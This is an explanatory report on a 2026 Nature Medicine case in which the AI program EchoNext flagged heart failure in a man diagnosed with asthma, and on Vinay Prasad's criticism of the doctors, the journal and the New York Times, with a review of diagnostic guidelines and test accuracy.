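# The Nature Medicine report of AI detecting heart failure from an EKG, and Vinay Prasad's criticism of it

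## The patient, the tests and what happened

On June 22, 2026, the journal *Nature Medicine* published an account of a 45-year-old man whom doctors at a New York emergency department had treated for asthma and sent home. EchoNext, an artificial intelligence program on trial at the hospital, then flagged his electrocardiogram, a routine recording of the heart's electrical activity. A scan found severe heart failure, and he later received a heart transplant. The New York Times covered the case the same day in Gina Kolata's *Doctors thought it was asthma. A.I. flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), which opens by saying that AI most likely saved the man's life. The oncologist Vinay Prasad responded in the blog post *AI will beat your doctor*, arguing that the case involved poor care and poor reporting and was no evidence that a program had outdone competent doctors.

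### The heart and its tests

An electrocardiogram (ECG or EKG) picks up the electrical signal that makes the heart muscle contract. A technician sticks electrodes to the chest, arms and legs, the patient lies still, and the machine prints a line that repeats a pattern with each heartbeat. The emergency physician Laura Hagopian explains the pattern in Code & Cure's *AI Caught The Heart Failure Nobody Saw*, a podcast episode about the case. The line shows a small bump as the signal crosses the upper chambers of the heart, then a tall spike as it spreads through the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. A rounder wave appears last, as the muscle resets. The test takes about five minutes and needs no preparation, so emergency departments do one on almost anyone with chest pain or trouble breathing. Doctors mostly use it to look for abnormal rhythms,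 blocked coronary arteries and old heart attacks, according to a press release from NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), the hospital system where the case took place.

An ECG gives only indirect information about the heart's shape and strength. To see those, doctors use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that produces a moving picture of the chambers, walls and valves. It is the normal way to confirm structural heart disease, meaning disease of the heart's muscle, valves or chambers. A full study can take an hour and needs a trained technician, plus a physician to interpret the images. Hagopian can't just run one at the bedside in her emergency department; she orders it, and the patient goes to a separate laboratory. EchoNext exists because an echocardiogram costs more and takes more effort than an ECG. It uses the ECG to estimate which patients should have an echocardiogram.

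The number that matters most in this case comes from the echocardiogram. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after the squeeze) ÷ volume when full

A ventricle that holds 120 milliliters when full and 50 after it contracts has ejected 70, for an ejection fraction of about 58 percent. This is healthy and does not mean that the heart is working at little more than half strength. The normal range runs from roughly 50 or 55 percent, depending on the laboratory, to about 70. EchoNext's developers counted 45 percent or less as disease, according to the review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*. At 10 percent, a ventricle would have to hold 700 milliliters to eject the same 70, which is more than any heart can stretch to hold. A failing heart does enlarge and beat faster,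 which makes up part of the shortfall for a while.

In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only at raised pressure. The heart keeps beating, despite the name, and people can live with the condition for years. Some, especially younger people, feel fairly well until the condition is advanced.

Heart failure can look a lot like asthma. When the left ventricle fails to clear the blood arriving from the lungs, pressure builds up in the lungs' vessels and fluid seeps into the tissue around the airways. The patient becomes breathless and coughs, and may wheeze; doctors used to call this "cardiac asthma". In true asthma, the problem starts in the airways, where the muscle tightens and the lining swells. Northwestern Medicine's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Saving the Lives of People With Heart Failure* gives this overlap with respiratory disease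 as a reason doctors often miss heart failure or mistake it for something else. Hagopian would think of the heart if a patient had swollen legs, breathlessness that had built up over a couple of weeks and got worse on the stairs, and a high result on a blood test called BNP.

The dispute involves two kinds of blood test. One measures a marker of cardiac injury, a substance that damaged heart muscle leaks into the blood, nearly always the protein troponin. Doctors order this test mainly to find heart attacks, though heart failure, a racing heart and kidney disease can also raise troponin. The other measures a natriuretic peptide, such as BNP, one of a family of hormones that heart muscle releases when pressure stretches it. This second test therefore bears more directly on whether a breathless patient has heart failure.

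### The article and the people

"A case of artificial intelligence-enhanced diagnostics leading to heart transplantation" has 17 authors, with H. S. Hartman listed first. *Nature Medicine* published it as a Correspondence, one of the journal's short formats. The details of the article given below come from the hospital's own summary and from commentators' reports and quotations.

Its senior author, listed last, is Pierre Elias, a cardiologist at Columbia University and the medical director for artificial intelligence at NewYork-Presbyterian. He led the team that built EchoNext and is the founder and chief executive of Pathway Labs, which markets it. On June 23, the day after the article appeared, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared EchoNext for use and that the company had raised $8.5 million in initial financing. NewYork-Presbyterian, which treated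 the patient, ran the trial and supplied the fullest public account of the case, invested in that round and so has a stake in the product.

Kolata reports on medicine for the New York Times. She interviewed Elias and two doctors outside the author group: Roxana Mehran, the president of the American College of Cardiology, and Travis Zack, the chief medical officer of OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot company that had agreed to offer EchoNext to its users.

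Prasad is a cancer and blood specialist and a professor of epidemiology and biostatistics at the University of California, San Francisco. He practices neither cardiology nor emergency medicine. He was known for criticizing weak medical evidence long before this case. In May 2025 he took charge of the FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which regulates vaccines and biotech therapies (pharmaphorum, *CBER chief Vinay Prasad to leave FDA once again*). On June 18 the agency's commissioner gave him a second post, chief medical and scientific officer, which Al-Faruque (2025), in *Makary names Prasad as FDA's chief medical and scientific officer*, described as an advisory role across the whole agency. He left under pressure at the end of July and was back in less than two weeks, according to AP's *Ousted FDA vaccine chief Vinay Prasad is returning to the agency* (2025). He left for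 good at the end of April 2026, nearly two months before the case appeared (AABB, *Katherine Szarama Named Acting CBER Director*, 2026). He revived his own blog on June 2, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog that follows medical regulation.

### From the emergency department to the transplant

In February 2025, the patient went to the emergency department of NewYork-Presbyterian Queens. He had a cough and had been getting shorter of breath for four days. He had recently breathed wildfire smoke on a visit to California.

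NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* has the most detailed description of what the doctors found. The patient's heart was beating fast, and his oxygen level was normal. Through the stethoscope, the doctors heard only faint sounds of air moving in both lungs, which can happen when narrowed airways let little air through. A blood marker of cardiac injury was "mildly increased", but his other laboratory results and chest X-ray were normal.

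He also had an ECG, which was abnormal. Kolata writes that it gave no clear diagnosis but raised the possibility of coronary heart disease, which is rare at his age and which he turned out not to have.

The doctors diagnosed asthma. They gave him a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways, and steroids, which reduce swelling in them. He felt better, and they discharged him with asthma medicine and an inhaler. The diagnosis was understandable given his cough, the smoke, his faint breath sounds, the clear X-ray and his improvement on asthma treatment. The raised marker and the abnormal ECG did not fit it, and the argument over the quality of his care is mostly about how much weight those two results should have had.

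In most hospitals, no one would have investigated further until he got worse. But NewYork-Presbyterian was running the SAGE trial, a study of whether AI screening of ECGs in emergency departments leads doctors to find and treat more structural heart disease. In the hospital's video *Groundbreaking AI models transform cardiovascular diagnosis*, Elias gives the trial's size as 54,000 patients in eight emergency departments. As part of the trial, EchoNext analyzed the patient's ECG and rated him at high risk. Elias describes the result as coming to him personally, which would mean the program's developer was among the people who acted on its alert.

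About a week after the visit, the team called the patient back for an echocardiogram. His ejection fraction was 10 percent, and his mitral valve, which should stop blood in the left ventricle from flowing back toward the lungs, was leaking. Weak heart muscle often causes such a leak, because the ventricle stretches and pulls the valve's two flaps apart. The leak also meant that less than 10 percent of the blood in the ventricle was going forward to the body with each beat, since the ejection fraction includes blood that flows backward.

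Genetic testing then found a probable cause, a rare variant in the gene *LMNA*, which encodes lamins, proteins that support the wall of the cell nucleus. Variants in this gene can cause dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, and they carry a risk of sudden death from an abnormal heart rhythm. So neither the smoke nor asthma explains his heart condition, though the smoke may well have irritated his lungs and helped bring him to the hospital.

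After the scan, doctors tried the usual drugs for heart failure, but the patient continued to get worse. They then put in a temporary mechanical pump to take over part of the heart's work. He received a transplant six months after the diagnosis, which puts the operation in about August or September of 2025, and he was at home by the time of the podcast. Kolata's article goes from the genetic result to the transplant in two sentences and leaves out the drugs and the pump.

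### Where the accounts differ

Nobody disputes the broad sequence of events, but accounts differ on the details of the first visit, which determine how obvious the heart failure should have been.

| | NewYork-Presbyterian | Kolata | Prasad | Code & Cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | Productive | Coughing up blood | Not mentioned | Cough |
| Breathing | Worsening breathlessness, normal oxygen | Not getting much air to his lungs | Shortness of breath | Trouble breathing |
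| Smoking | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Smoker | Some tobacco use |
| Cardiac marker | Mildly increased, unnamed | Not mentioned | Elevated, "almost surely" troponin | Not mentioned |
| ECG | No reading given | Abnormal, possible coronary disease | Clearly abnormal | Some abnormalities |
| Ejection fraction | No figure given | 10 percent | Diminished | No figure given |

The blood is the most troubling of these. A productive cough brings something up, usually mucus, but a doctor whose patient is coughing up blood has to consider pneumonia, a clot in the lung and fluid from a failing heart. Kolata attributes the detail to the patient, who was presumably recalling it more than a year later, while the hospital's version presumably comes from the medical record. Both could be right if there were streaks of blood in the mucus and he did not mention them, or if he did and nobody wrote it down,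 but the public accounts do not have enough detail to tell.

The accounts of his breathing may not conflict. A person can labor for breath and still have a normal oxygen level, and Kolata's phrase about air could be a lay rendering of the faint breath sounds. The severity of his breathlessness is less clear. Elias described him to Kolata as an "otherwise healthy" man with "mild shortness of breath". In the same article, the patient described finding it harder and harder to breathe, and according to the hospital's summary, his breathlessness got steadily worse over the four days.

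The two people who mention the patient's smoking are Hagopian, who admires what EchoNext did, and Prasad, who thinks the case proves little. Both were working from the journal article, so the detail is very likely in it. How much he smoked is less clear, since Hagopian's "some tobacco use" is milder than Prasad's "smoker". Tobacco harms both the lungs and the arteries of the heart, so it could have led a doctor to suspect either organ, but it fits awkwardly with "otherwise healthy".

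Kolata reports that the patient returned for the echocardiogram one week after his emergency visit. Elias told Kolata that EchoNext reads an ECG less than ten minutes after the test, and he says in the hospital's video that his team ordered the echocardiogram urgently. No reason for the delay appears in any of the accounts. It could have been the time needed to review the alert, reach him by phone or find a slot in the laboratory. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the emergency doctors could have seen the program's result before they sent him home with an inhaler. He had an ejection fraction of 10 percent and a gene variant linked to sudden death, so a week was a long time to wait.

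### What the accounts leave out

The journal article itself doesn't name the marker of cardiac injury or give its value, which is one of Prasad's main complaints. He guesses that it was troponin, and that is a good guess. But "mildly increased" could mean just over the laboratory's limit, which is common among sick patients in an emergency department, or several times the limit, which is much harder to dismiss. It would also help to know whether the doctors repeated the test. They usually do so after a few hours, because a rising level suggests new damage, while a steady one suggests a long-standing problem.

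The public accounts of the physical examination are incomplete. They give a fast heart rate, a normal oxygen level and faint breath sounds, but no blood pressure and nothing on the signs doctors look for in heart failure, such as bulging neck veins, crackling at the base of the lungs or swollen legs. Prasad suspects that the patient had some of these signs and that the clinical note is not honest about them. He offers no evidence for that, and a normal examination would be just as consistent with the public accounts. He could see the echocardiogram but not the chest X-ray, so he could not check whether the X-ray was as clear as the doctors thought.

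The accounts also include no family history, which would have been useful because *LMNA* disease runs in families. They omit the wording of the emergency department's own ECG reading, who made it, and whether the doctors who discharged him arranged for him to see a cardiologist later. A planned appointment would make the discharge look much more careful.

Nobody has reported whether the doctors measured a natriuretic peptide, such as BNP. The hospital said his other laboratory tests were normal but did not list them. If BNP was among them, the doctors had a good reason to suspect something other than his heart, and the case would be unusual, because a heart this weak nearly always raises BNP. If they never ordered the test, they skipped a cheap blood test that would very probably have sent him for an echocardiogram that same day.

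## What Prasad argues and what the report's defenders say

Prasad thinks that, even with these gaps, the published details show the doctors should have ordered an echocardiogram before they discharged the patient. Most of his post follows from that claim. EchoNext's defenders mostly don't deny it outright. They argue that emergency doctors routinely miss patients like this one, and that a program that catches some of them is worth having.

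### Prasad's argument

Prasad's post is angry, but he rates medical AI highly. He writes that it already surpasses many doctors at diagnosis and at advising patients on treatment, and that he has "no doubt" it will soon surpass great doctors too. He cites nothing for either claim. He writes of this patient, "Thank God we had AI." He objects to treating the case as proof that AI has overtaken doctors.

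He starts from who the patient was. Any hospital will test the heart of a 45-year-old male smoker who is short of breath, Prasad says, and if readers know of one that doesn't, he offers to alert his lawyer friends. The doctors in Queens did begin to test the heart. They took an ECG and measured a marker of cardiac injury, and both results were abnormal. By then, in Prasad's view, most doctors would agree that the patient needed a full cardiac workup, including an echocardiogram. Instead the doctors sent him home with "albuterol and a prayer". (Albuterol is the usual drug in an asthma inhaler.)

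An echocardiogram that day would almost certainly have shown the heart failure, since an ejection fraction of 10 percent is hard to miss on a moving picture of the heart. Prasad doesn't say this, presumably because it is obvious to a doctor. Ordinary practice would therefore have led to the same scan as EchoNext did, about a week sooner. The program made a difference because the doctors had skipped a step. That makes it a useful backstop, but the case doesn't show how EchoNext compares with a doctor who does the job properly, because in Prasad's telling none of the doctors did.

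For the argument to hold, the emergency doctors only had to see from the ECG that the heart needed a closer look, not recognize heart failure. EchoNext didn't diagnose heart failure either. It rated the patient as high risk, and people then ordered the echocardiogram that showed heart failure. The fair comparison is therefore between a doctor's decision to send someone for an echocardiogram and the program's risk rating.

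Still, Prasad describes the patient selectively, as a smoker with a raised marker and an abnormal ECG. He leaves out nearly everything that made asthma plausible, including the wildfire smoke and the improvement on treatment, and mentions the chest X-ray only to complain that he couldn't look at it. A doctor who considered those findings might have given a mildly raised marker less weight than Prasad does, and his summary makes the discharge look more reckless than the hospital's account does. But the findings don't justify the discharge, since a man can have irritated lungs and a failing heart at once.

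### What he observed and what he inferred

Prasad writes with much the same confidence whether or not he could check a claim. The table groups his main claims by the evidence he had for them.

| Prasad's claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The marker of cardiac injury was raised | The journal article, in the words "mildly increased" |
| The ECG was clearly abnormal | The patient's ECG, with a comment from a cardiologist |
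| The heart was pumping weakly | The echocardiogram, which he reviewed |
| The marker was troponin | A guess, which he marks with "almost surely" |
| Most doctors would have ordered a full cardiac workup | His professional judgment, with no guideline or survey cited |
| The hospital would have settled a lawsuit | A prediction, which he marks with "I suspect" |
| The examination notes are dishonest | A suspicion, with no evidence offered |

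The cardiologist is John Mandrola, who hosts a weekly podcast for health professionals. Prasad gives his own verdict on the ECG, then introduces Mandrola's comment without paraphrasing it. Prasad treats cancer, so it was sensible to turn to a cardiologist, but Mandrola is not independent of him because the two have worked together for years on the newsletter Sensible Medicine. In his own text, Prasad never names the abnormality, so he gives no wave or interval that another doctor could check. On June 26, four days after the case appeared, Mandrola's podcast, This Week in Cardiology (2026), listed "interpreting medical tests and AI ECG reading" among its topics, but the listing does not name the patient or the program.

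Prasad doesn't really need Mandrola for this point. Elias and Mehran also call the ECG abnormal, as does Hagopian, who said on Code & Cure that she could see some abnormalities in it herself. Their agreement supports him a little less than it seems to, because "abnormal" covers everything from a harmless quirk in how the signal travels to a heart attack in progress, and the dispute is about where in that range this ECG fell. Kolata gives the most specific description, reporting that the ECG suggested possible coronary disease. That favors Prasad somewhat, since the ECG pointed to the heart, even if to the wrong disease.

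Prasad's suspicion that the clinical note hides signs of heart failure is the weakest part of his post. The emergency doctors presumably wrote the note while they still believed they were treating asthma, so they knew of no missed diagnosis to hide. A hurried examination would explain the missing signs better than a false record would. A hematologist who commented under the post guessed something similar, that a doctor had waved a stethoscope over the patient's shirt.

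Prasad seems to have become suspicious because he was annoyed that the report didn't name the marker. Authors who leave out a laboratory value may have left out other things, and he writes that he no longer trusts the report to be faithful. The omission is a fair reason to ask for the records, but it isn't evidence of what they contain. He should have left this suspicion out, since his main argument is just as strong without it.

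The missing value, which Prasad faults the journal for leaving out, is a problem for him too. Without it, he can't tell whether the doctors dismissed a trivial rise or an alarming one, and he would need to know that to support his charge of "borderline malpractice." He can still say that the article fails to show that competent doctors would have missed the disease, because its authors presented the case and it was up to them to show this.

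### The charges against the journal and the newspaper

Prasad argues that anyone who publishes a case report "extolling the benefits of AI" should report every laboratory value and provide all the raw images. He writes that his intern would have done better than this article. The unnamed marker and the missing chest X-ray matter to the dispute because a reader would use those results to judge how misleading the patient's illness really was.

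Prasad also blames the editors of *Nature Medicine*. He finds it hard to believe that any of them has clinical expertise, and he wants the journal to have practicing clinicians on staff if it is going to publish clinical research. He cites a retracted trial of chemotherapy timing as an earlier failure. He judges the editors by the articles they publish, and gives no information about who handled this report or whether outside reviewers saw it.

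Prasad says less about the New York Times, but he thinks its story did a disservice and that newspapers should employ people with medical expertise or stop covering medicine. He doesn't quote Kolata's article or point to an error in it. He also doesn't mention that she asked a leading cardiologist about the ECG and printed an answer that supports his main point. A careful reader could have learned from that answer that the program had caught something a cardiologist would have followed up.

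### Did anyone claim that AI had outdone doctors?

Prasad describes the article as claiming that AI can do "what no doctor did", and he objects to the idea that AI has "transcended physicians". The passages other outlets have quoted from the article are more careful. The one quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026), a weekly digest, calls the patient a "sentinel case", roughly a first case that points to something wider. It says that AI analysis of the ECG helped to find a disease that doctors could have overlooked because of its "atypical presentation".

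Another passage, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors*, presents the patient as the first whose advanced heart failure was "AI-detected" and led to a transplant. The report also lists two more firsts for the same program: a patient who had a narrowed aortic valve replaced through a catheter, and one who had a leaking mitral valve surgically repaired. According to the report, the three cases "demonstrate the real-world applicability of AI-based diagnostics". But these are mostly claims about being first, and a program can be the first to lead to a patient's transplant without doing anything a doctor couldn't.

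Prasad and the authors disagree mainly about why doctors missed the diagnosis. The authors attribute this to an "atypical presentation" of the disease. Prasad blames the doctors, and he regards a breathless smoker with a raised cardiac marker as a very typical heart patient. Both could be partly right, since some of the patient's findings pointed to his heart and several pointed to his lungs.

Elias has come much closer to making the claim that Prasad attacks. In NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance*, he says that doctors can now diagnose dangerous conditions "that the human eye can't". In August 2025, he told Physics World that he had read more than 10,000 ECGs in his career and could not see in them what an AI model can detect. So Prasad did not make up the view he criticizes, but his criticism would have been stronger if he had quoted Elias instead of attributing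 the claim to the article.

### Elias: many ECGs are abnormal

In his main defense, Elias told Kolata, "The ECG is abnormal, but many ECGs are abnormal." He said that ordering an echocardiogram for each of them would "probably bankrupt health care".

Elias's team analyzes nearly 500,000 ECGs a year. If a quarter of them were abnormal, a figure chosen only for illustration, following up each one with an echocardiogram would mean about 125,000 scans. At up to an hour each, those scans would take up to about 60 technicians working full time, not counting the time physicians need to read the images. Some of those patients would be getting a scan anyway, but the extra load would still be huge.

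Elias is surely right about this, but Prasad never proposed it. He wants an echocardiogram for a breathless smoker who has both an abnormal ECG and a raised cardiac marker, and far fewer patients meet those criteria than have an abnormal ECG. Whether Prasad's rule is affordable depends on how many do, and neither he nor Elias gives a number. NewYork-Presbyterian could presumably count them from its own records.

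Elias's remark contains a better argument. Emergency doctors see abnormal ECGs all day, and very few come from 45-year-olds whose hearts have nearly stopped pumping. This patient's ECG looks like an obvious warning now that the outcome is known, but on the day it was one of many that looked somewhat abnormal. A program that can pick out the dangerous ones would help even if each seems obvious in hindsight. That is a good reason to want a tool like EchoNext, and it supports the claim that AI can help busy doctors choose whom to scan, which Prasad accepts.

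Elias also told Kolata that it would be "shocking" to say from the ECG that an "otherwise healthy" 45-year-old with mild breathlessness had "horrendous heart failure". This is true as well, but Prasad doesn't argue that the emergency doctors should have diagnosed heart failure from an ECG, and EchoNext didn't make that diagnosis either. Elias's description of the patient is as selective as Prasad's. Elias leaves out the raised marker, which makes the ECG seem like the only sign of heart trouble, while Prasad leaves out the evidence for asthma.

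Elias's remark about the human eye is hard to reconcile with another view Kolata attributes to him. In Kolata's paraphrase, AI finds patterns that humans miss, including some that "can seem obvious" on closer examination, and this patient's ECG is the example. By that description, doctors could have seen the pattern but overlooked it. A program adds something new to medicine when it detects patterns that doctors couldn't see even with more time and better training. If doctors can see a pattern but are too rushed to act on it, a program is one remedy among several, along with more staff or a rule that sends such patients to a cardiologist.

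However, EchoNext may have flagged the ECG because of a faint pattern separate from the abnormalities that Hagopian and Mandrola could see. Hagopian wondered about this on the podcast, and her co-host, the AI researcher Vasanth Sarathy, explained that software can highlight the stretch of an ECG that most influenced such a program, but can't show why that stretch mattered. So the visible abnormalities show that a doctor had grounds to order the scan, but not that the program flagged the ECG for the same reason.

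### Mehran and Hagopian: emergency rooms miss things

Mehran, the president of the American College of Cardiology, concedes more than Elias does. In Kolata's paraphrase, she agreed that the ECG was abnormal and said that a cardiologist "sitting in a quiet office" would have asked for an echocardiogram. She added that it is all too easy to overlook that scan in a busy emergency room, and called it "the kind of story we see all the time."

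Mehran, who called the case a dramatic example of what AI can do, nearly shares Prasad's premise here, but they compare the emergency doctors with different groups. Prasad says most doctors would have ordered the workup, while Mehran says a cardiologist with time to think would have, so a decent emergency physician could miss it on a bad shift. None of the accounts describes how busy the department in Queens was that day, so her explanation is plausible but untested. It also doesn't fully fit what the doctors did. They took the ECG and measured the marker, so they had considered a heart problem, but it is unclear why they didn't pursue it after both results were abnormal.

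Her remark that doctors see such stories all the time can support either side. If emergency departments often miss patients like this one, it is harsh to single out these doctors, and a program that runs on every ECG could help many people. She thinks it could also narrow disparities, because heart problems in women and patients of color often go unnoticed. But a mistake is still a mistake when many doctors make it. The more often hurried doctors overlook findings they know how to interpret, the more EchoNext's value comes from being unaffected by time pressure, and the less this case has to do with detecting things doctors can't.

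Elias has made the same point more broadly. In an interview with ColumbiaDoctors, the physicians' practice of Columbia University, he said his team's findings suggest that cardiology "may be missing up to half" of new diagnoses of structural heart disease. Many of the patients in those findings never had an emergency visit like this one. But if he is even roughly right, missed disease is normal in American medicine, and Prasad's account, which blames a few bad doctors, is too narrow.

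Hagopian is the only emergency physician quoted here, and she is less critical of her colleagues than Prasad is. She said a patient who gets breathless after exposure to smoke and improves with a breathing treatment "doesn't scream heart disease." She described the program as a safety net and the patient's gene variant as a needle in a haystack. But she was judging the patient's history and didn't mention the raised marker of cardiac injury when she went through the case, so it's unclear whether that result would change her view.

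She also acknowledged that luck was involved, since the patient "happened to be at the right hospital" while the trial was running. She would like to run all her own ECGs through EchoNext, but she and Sarathy worried about what happens when a program flags many people who turn out to be fine. Someone has to call them back, scan them and read the images. The burden that Elias cites as a reason not to scan everyone with an abnormal ECG therefore applies to EchoNext too, though on a smaller scale that depends on how often its flags are right.

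### Majure: one link in a chain

David Majure, who directs the heart transplant service at NewYork-Presbyterian and Weill Cornell Medicine, makes the most modest claim for EchoNext. In the hospital's article, he credits the patient's survival to "a chain of people, decisions, and timing" and calls EchoNext "one important link". He says it helped the doctors "recognize the problem earlier and act faster".

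Prasad could agree with that. Majure compares the program only with a later diagnosis, and he doesn't claim that doctors couldn't have spotted the disease. He also leaves out the emergency visit, which was the step that failed. His employer ran that emergency department and has a stake in EchoNext, so he was unlikely to discuss the visit in the hospital's article.

### What they agree on and where they part

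None of this is a reply to Prasad. Elias and Mehran spoke to Kolata before Prasad wrote his post, and neither Majure nor Hagopian mentions him. No public reply from the article's authors, *Nature Medicine* or the New York Times had turned up as of early December 2026.

The trade press doesn't seem to have covered the criticism much either. Advisory Board's *A routine ED visit, a life-saving AI catch*, a briefing for health care managers dated August 3, repeats what Elias and Mehran told Kolata and includes no dissent. TechTarget reported that the patient's laboratory tests "appeared normal". Anyone who learned of the case there would not know about the raised marker, so they would have little reason to suspect that the doctors had missed anything.

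Both sides accept that the ECG was abnormal and that the patient was better off because EchoNext flagged it. Neither side claims that the program made the diagnosis alone, since it took an echocardiogram to find the heart failure. They part over four questions:

1. Should the emergency doctors have found the disease without help? Prasad thinks almost any competent doctor would have ordered the scan. Mehran says this of a cardiologist with time to spare, and the authors call the presentation atypical.
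2. Can EchoNext detect disease that good doctors can't, or does it mainly catch what rushed doctors overlook? Elias has said both. Prasad expects AI to surpass even great doctors soon but sees no sign of it in this case.
3. How much can one patient prove? The authors offer him, with two others, as a demonstration that AI diagnosis works in practice. Prasad thinks a rescue from poor care can't show that AI has overtaken doctors.
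4. What did *Nature Medicine* and the New York Times owe their readers? Prasad wants every laboratory value and image from the journal and in-house medical expertise at the newspaper, and neither has publicly defended its choices.

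## Whether the emergency department should have found the heart failure

Prasad's central claim is that a breathless 45-year-old smoker with a raised cardiac marker and an abnormal ECG should have an echocardiogram before he goes home. Published guidance supports a weaker claim. It gave the doctors in Queens good reason to order a blood test for heart strain or do a quick bedside ultrasound, and an abnormal result on either would have led to an echocardiogram. But it doesn't recommend a full echocardiogram for every patient who fits Prasad's description.

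### What the guidance recommends

*Advances in the management of acute decompensated heart failure* (Gottlieb, Bellolio and colleagues, 2025), a review by four emergency physicians, lists 24 possible causes of breathlessness, including asthma, toxic inhalation and heart failure. Guidelines on acute heart failure, meaning heart failure that has recently worsened, apply only once a doctor suspects it. Much of the dispute over this case is therefore about whether the doctors should have suspected heart failure.

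For a patient with suspected heart failure, Gottlieb and colleagues recommend an ECG, a chest X-ray, bedside ultrasound, troponin, a natriuretic peptide and routine blood tests, and suggest considering an echocardiogram. The 2016 European guideline had a similar list for patients admitted to hospital, according to the audit *Diagnosis and Treatment of Acute Heart Failure*. The guideline recommended an immediate echocardiogram for unstable patients, and one within 48 hours when doctors did not know the state of the heart. So even a hospital that suspected heart failure from the start could have followed that guideline without giving this patient an echocardiogram on the day he arrived.

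Gottlieb and colleagues write that an ECG can neither confirm nor exclude heart failure. If the ECG is abnormal, doctors should compare it with any older ECG and often repeat it. If troponin is raised, they normally measure it again. If it stays level, they look for some other strain on the heart.

A natriuretic peptide test is most useful when the cause of breathlessness is unclear. A BNP below 100 picograms per milliliter, or below 300 for the related peptide NT-proBNP, makes acute heart failure unlikely, so the doctor can look for another cause. In patients under 50, an NT-proBNP above 450 suggests heart failure and should lead to an echocardiogram. As many as a quarter of patients have a BNP between 100 and 500, which does little to confirm or rule out heart failure.

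Guidelines disagree about lung ultrasound. The main US guideline, *2022 AHA/ACC/HFSA guideline for the management of heart failure* (Heidenreich, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2022), relies on natriuretic peptides and doesn't mention lung ultrasound. The British and Canadian guidelines take the same approach, according to *A Comparison of Different Guidelines for the Treatment of Acute Heart Failure*. *Clinical Policy* (Silvers, Gemme and colleagues, 2022), written for the American College of Emergency Physicians, recommends lung ultrasound when the diagnosis is uncertain, provided that the department has the equipment and the doctor is proficient. ABEM, which certifies US emergency physicians, also wants lung ultrasound to play a significant role in diagnosis.

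The European Society of Cardiology issued a new guideline in August 2026, too late to apply to a visit in February 2025. The new recommendations listed by Guideline Central (2026) include none on diagnosing heart failure in an emergency department.

The doctors in Queens had to decide whether the patient's diagnosis was still uncertain when he was ready to leave.

The patient had two abnormal heart tests, and his asthma diagnosis rested on his symptoms and his response to treatment. Both the cardiologists' and the emergency physicians' guidance favors another quick test in that situation.

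### How accurate the quick tests are

Martindale and colleagues pooled studies of emergency patients with shortness of breath, and Silvers and colleagues summarize the results. The table gives the share of patients with heart failure whom each test detects and the share of patients without it who correctly test negative. The second figure for the X-ray is calculated from the published ratios.

| Test | Heart failure detected | Other patients cleared |
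|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray showing fluid in the lungs | 57% | about 88% |
| BNP, with 100 as the cutoff | 94% | 53% |
| Lung ultrasound | 85% | 93% |
| Bedside heart ultrasound showing a low ejection fraction | 81% | 81% |

BNP is good at ruling out heart failure but poor at confirming it, because lung clots, pneumonia, sepsis and kidney failure can also raise it. Its usual thresholds are less reliable in older patients and those with obesity, kidney trouble or earlier heart failure, according to *Machine learning to optimize use of natriuretic peptides*. This patient was 45 and had no known heart history, so he was a fairly good candidate for the test unless he was obese or had kidney disease.

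The X-ray is the weakest of the four at detecting heart failure, and the one the doctors in Queens had was clear. About 20 percent of emergency patients who turn out to have acute heart failure have no congestion on their X-ray, according to Gottlieb and colleagues. A meta-analysis from September 2026, *Diagnostic imaging modalities in Dyspnoea and suspected acute heart failure*, also concludes that a normal X-ray can't reliably rule out acute heart failure.

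Lung ultrasound takes a few minutes at most. The doctor looks for bright vertical streaks called B-lines, which appear when fluid has thickened the lung tissue. The test's accuracy varies considerably between studies. In *Lung Ultrasound Offers Fast and Reliable Exclusion of Heart Failure*, a study of 242 breathless patients, it detected 122 of the 128 who had acute heart failure. But it was also positive in 55 of the 114 who didn't, a far higher false-positive rate than in the pooled results.

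Lung ultrasound might well have missed this patient's heart failure. It detects fluid, and his lungs may have held little, since his oxygen level and X-ray were both normal. According to Gottlieb and colleagues' figures, fewer than 12 percent of patients with acute heart failure have no congestion, but he could have been one of them. A doctor who followed the emergency physicians' policy exactly could have scanned his lungs, seen no fluid and sent him home.

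Scanning his heart with the same probe would have been more useful. With training, emergency physicians agree reasonably well with cardiologists on whether the pumping is normal, moderately reduced or severely reduced. His ejection fraction of 10 percent was far into the severe range. The 81 percent in the table understates the chance of spotting a heart like his, because it includes patients with much milder weakness and patients whose hearts pump normally but fill badly. Hagopian told Code & Cure that echocardiograms aren't done in the emergency room, but she was describing a full echocardiogram. None of the public accounts mentions a bedside scan of his heart or lungs.

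### Weighing the findings

The wildfire smoke, the clear X-ray, his age and his productive cough all pointed away from the heart. At 45 he was young for heart failure, and a productive cough is somewhat less common in heart failure than in other causes of breathlessness. The abnormal ECG and the raised marker pointed toward the heart, while his smoking and fast heartbeat fit either diagnosis.

Likelihood ratios give a rough way to combine such findings. Each ratio is the number by which a finding multiplies the odds of disease. Gottlieb and colleagues report pooled ratios that work out to 0.6 for a productive cough, 0.48 for an X-ray without fluid and 2.9 for an ECG that suggests poor blood supply to the heart. The ECG that Kolata describes as pointing to possible coronary disease probably fits that last category.

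Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 percent of breathless 45-year-olds with no heart history have heart failure. The odds are then 1 to 9. Multiplying by all three ratios gives:

(1 ÷ 9) × 0.6 × 0.48 × 2.9 ≈ 0.093, or a chance of about 8.5 percent

The evidence for asthma and the evidence from the ECG nearly cancel out, so the doctor's estimate of the chance of heart failure barely changes. A BNP below 100 has a likelihood ratio of 0.14 and would have cut that chance to about 1 percent. A BNP between 1,000 and 1,500 has a likelihood ratio of 7.12 and would have raised it to about 40 percent.

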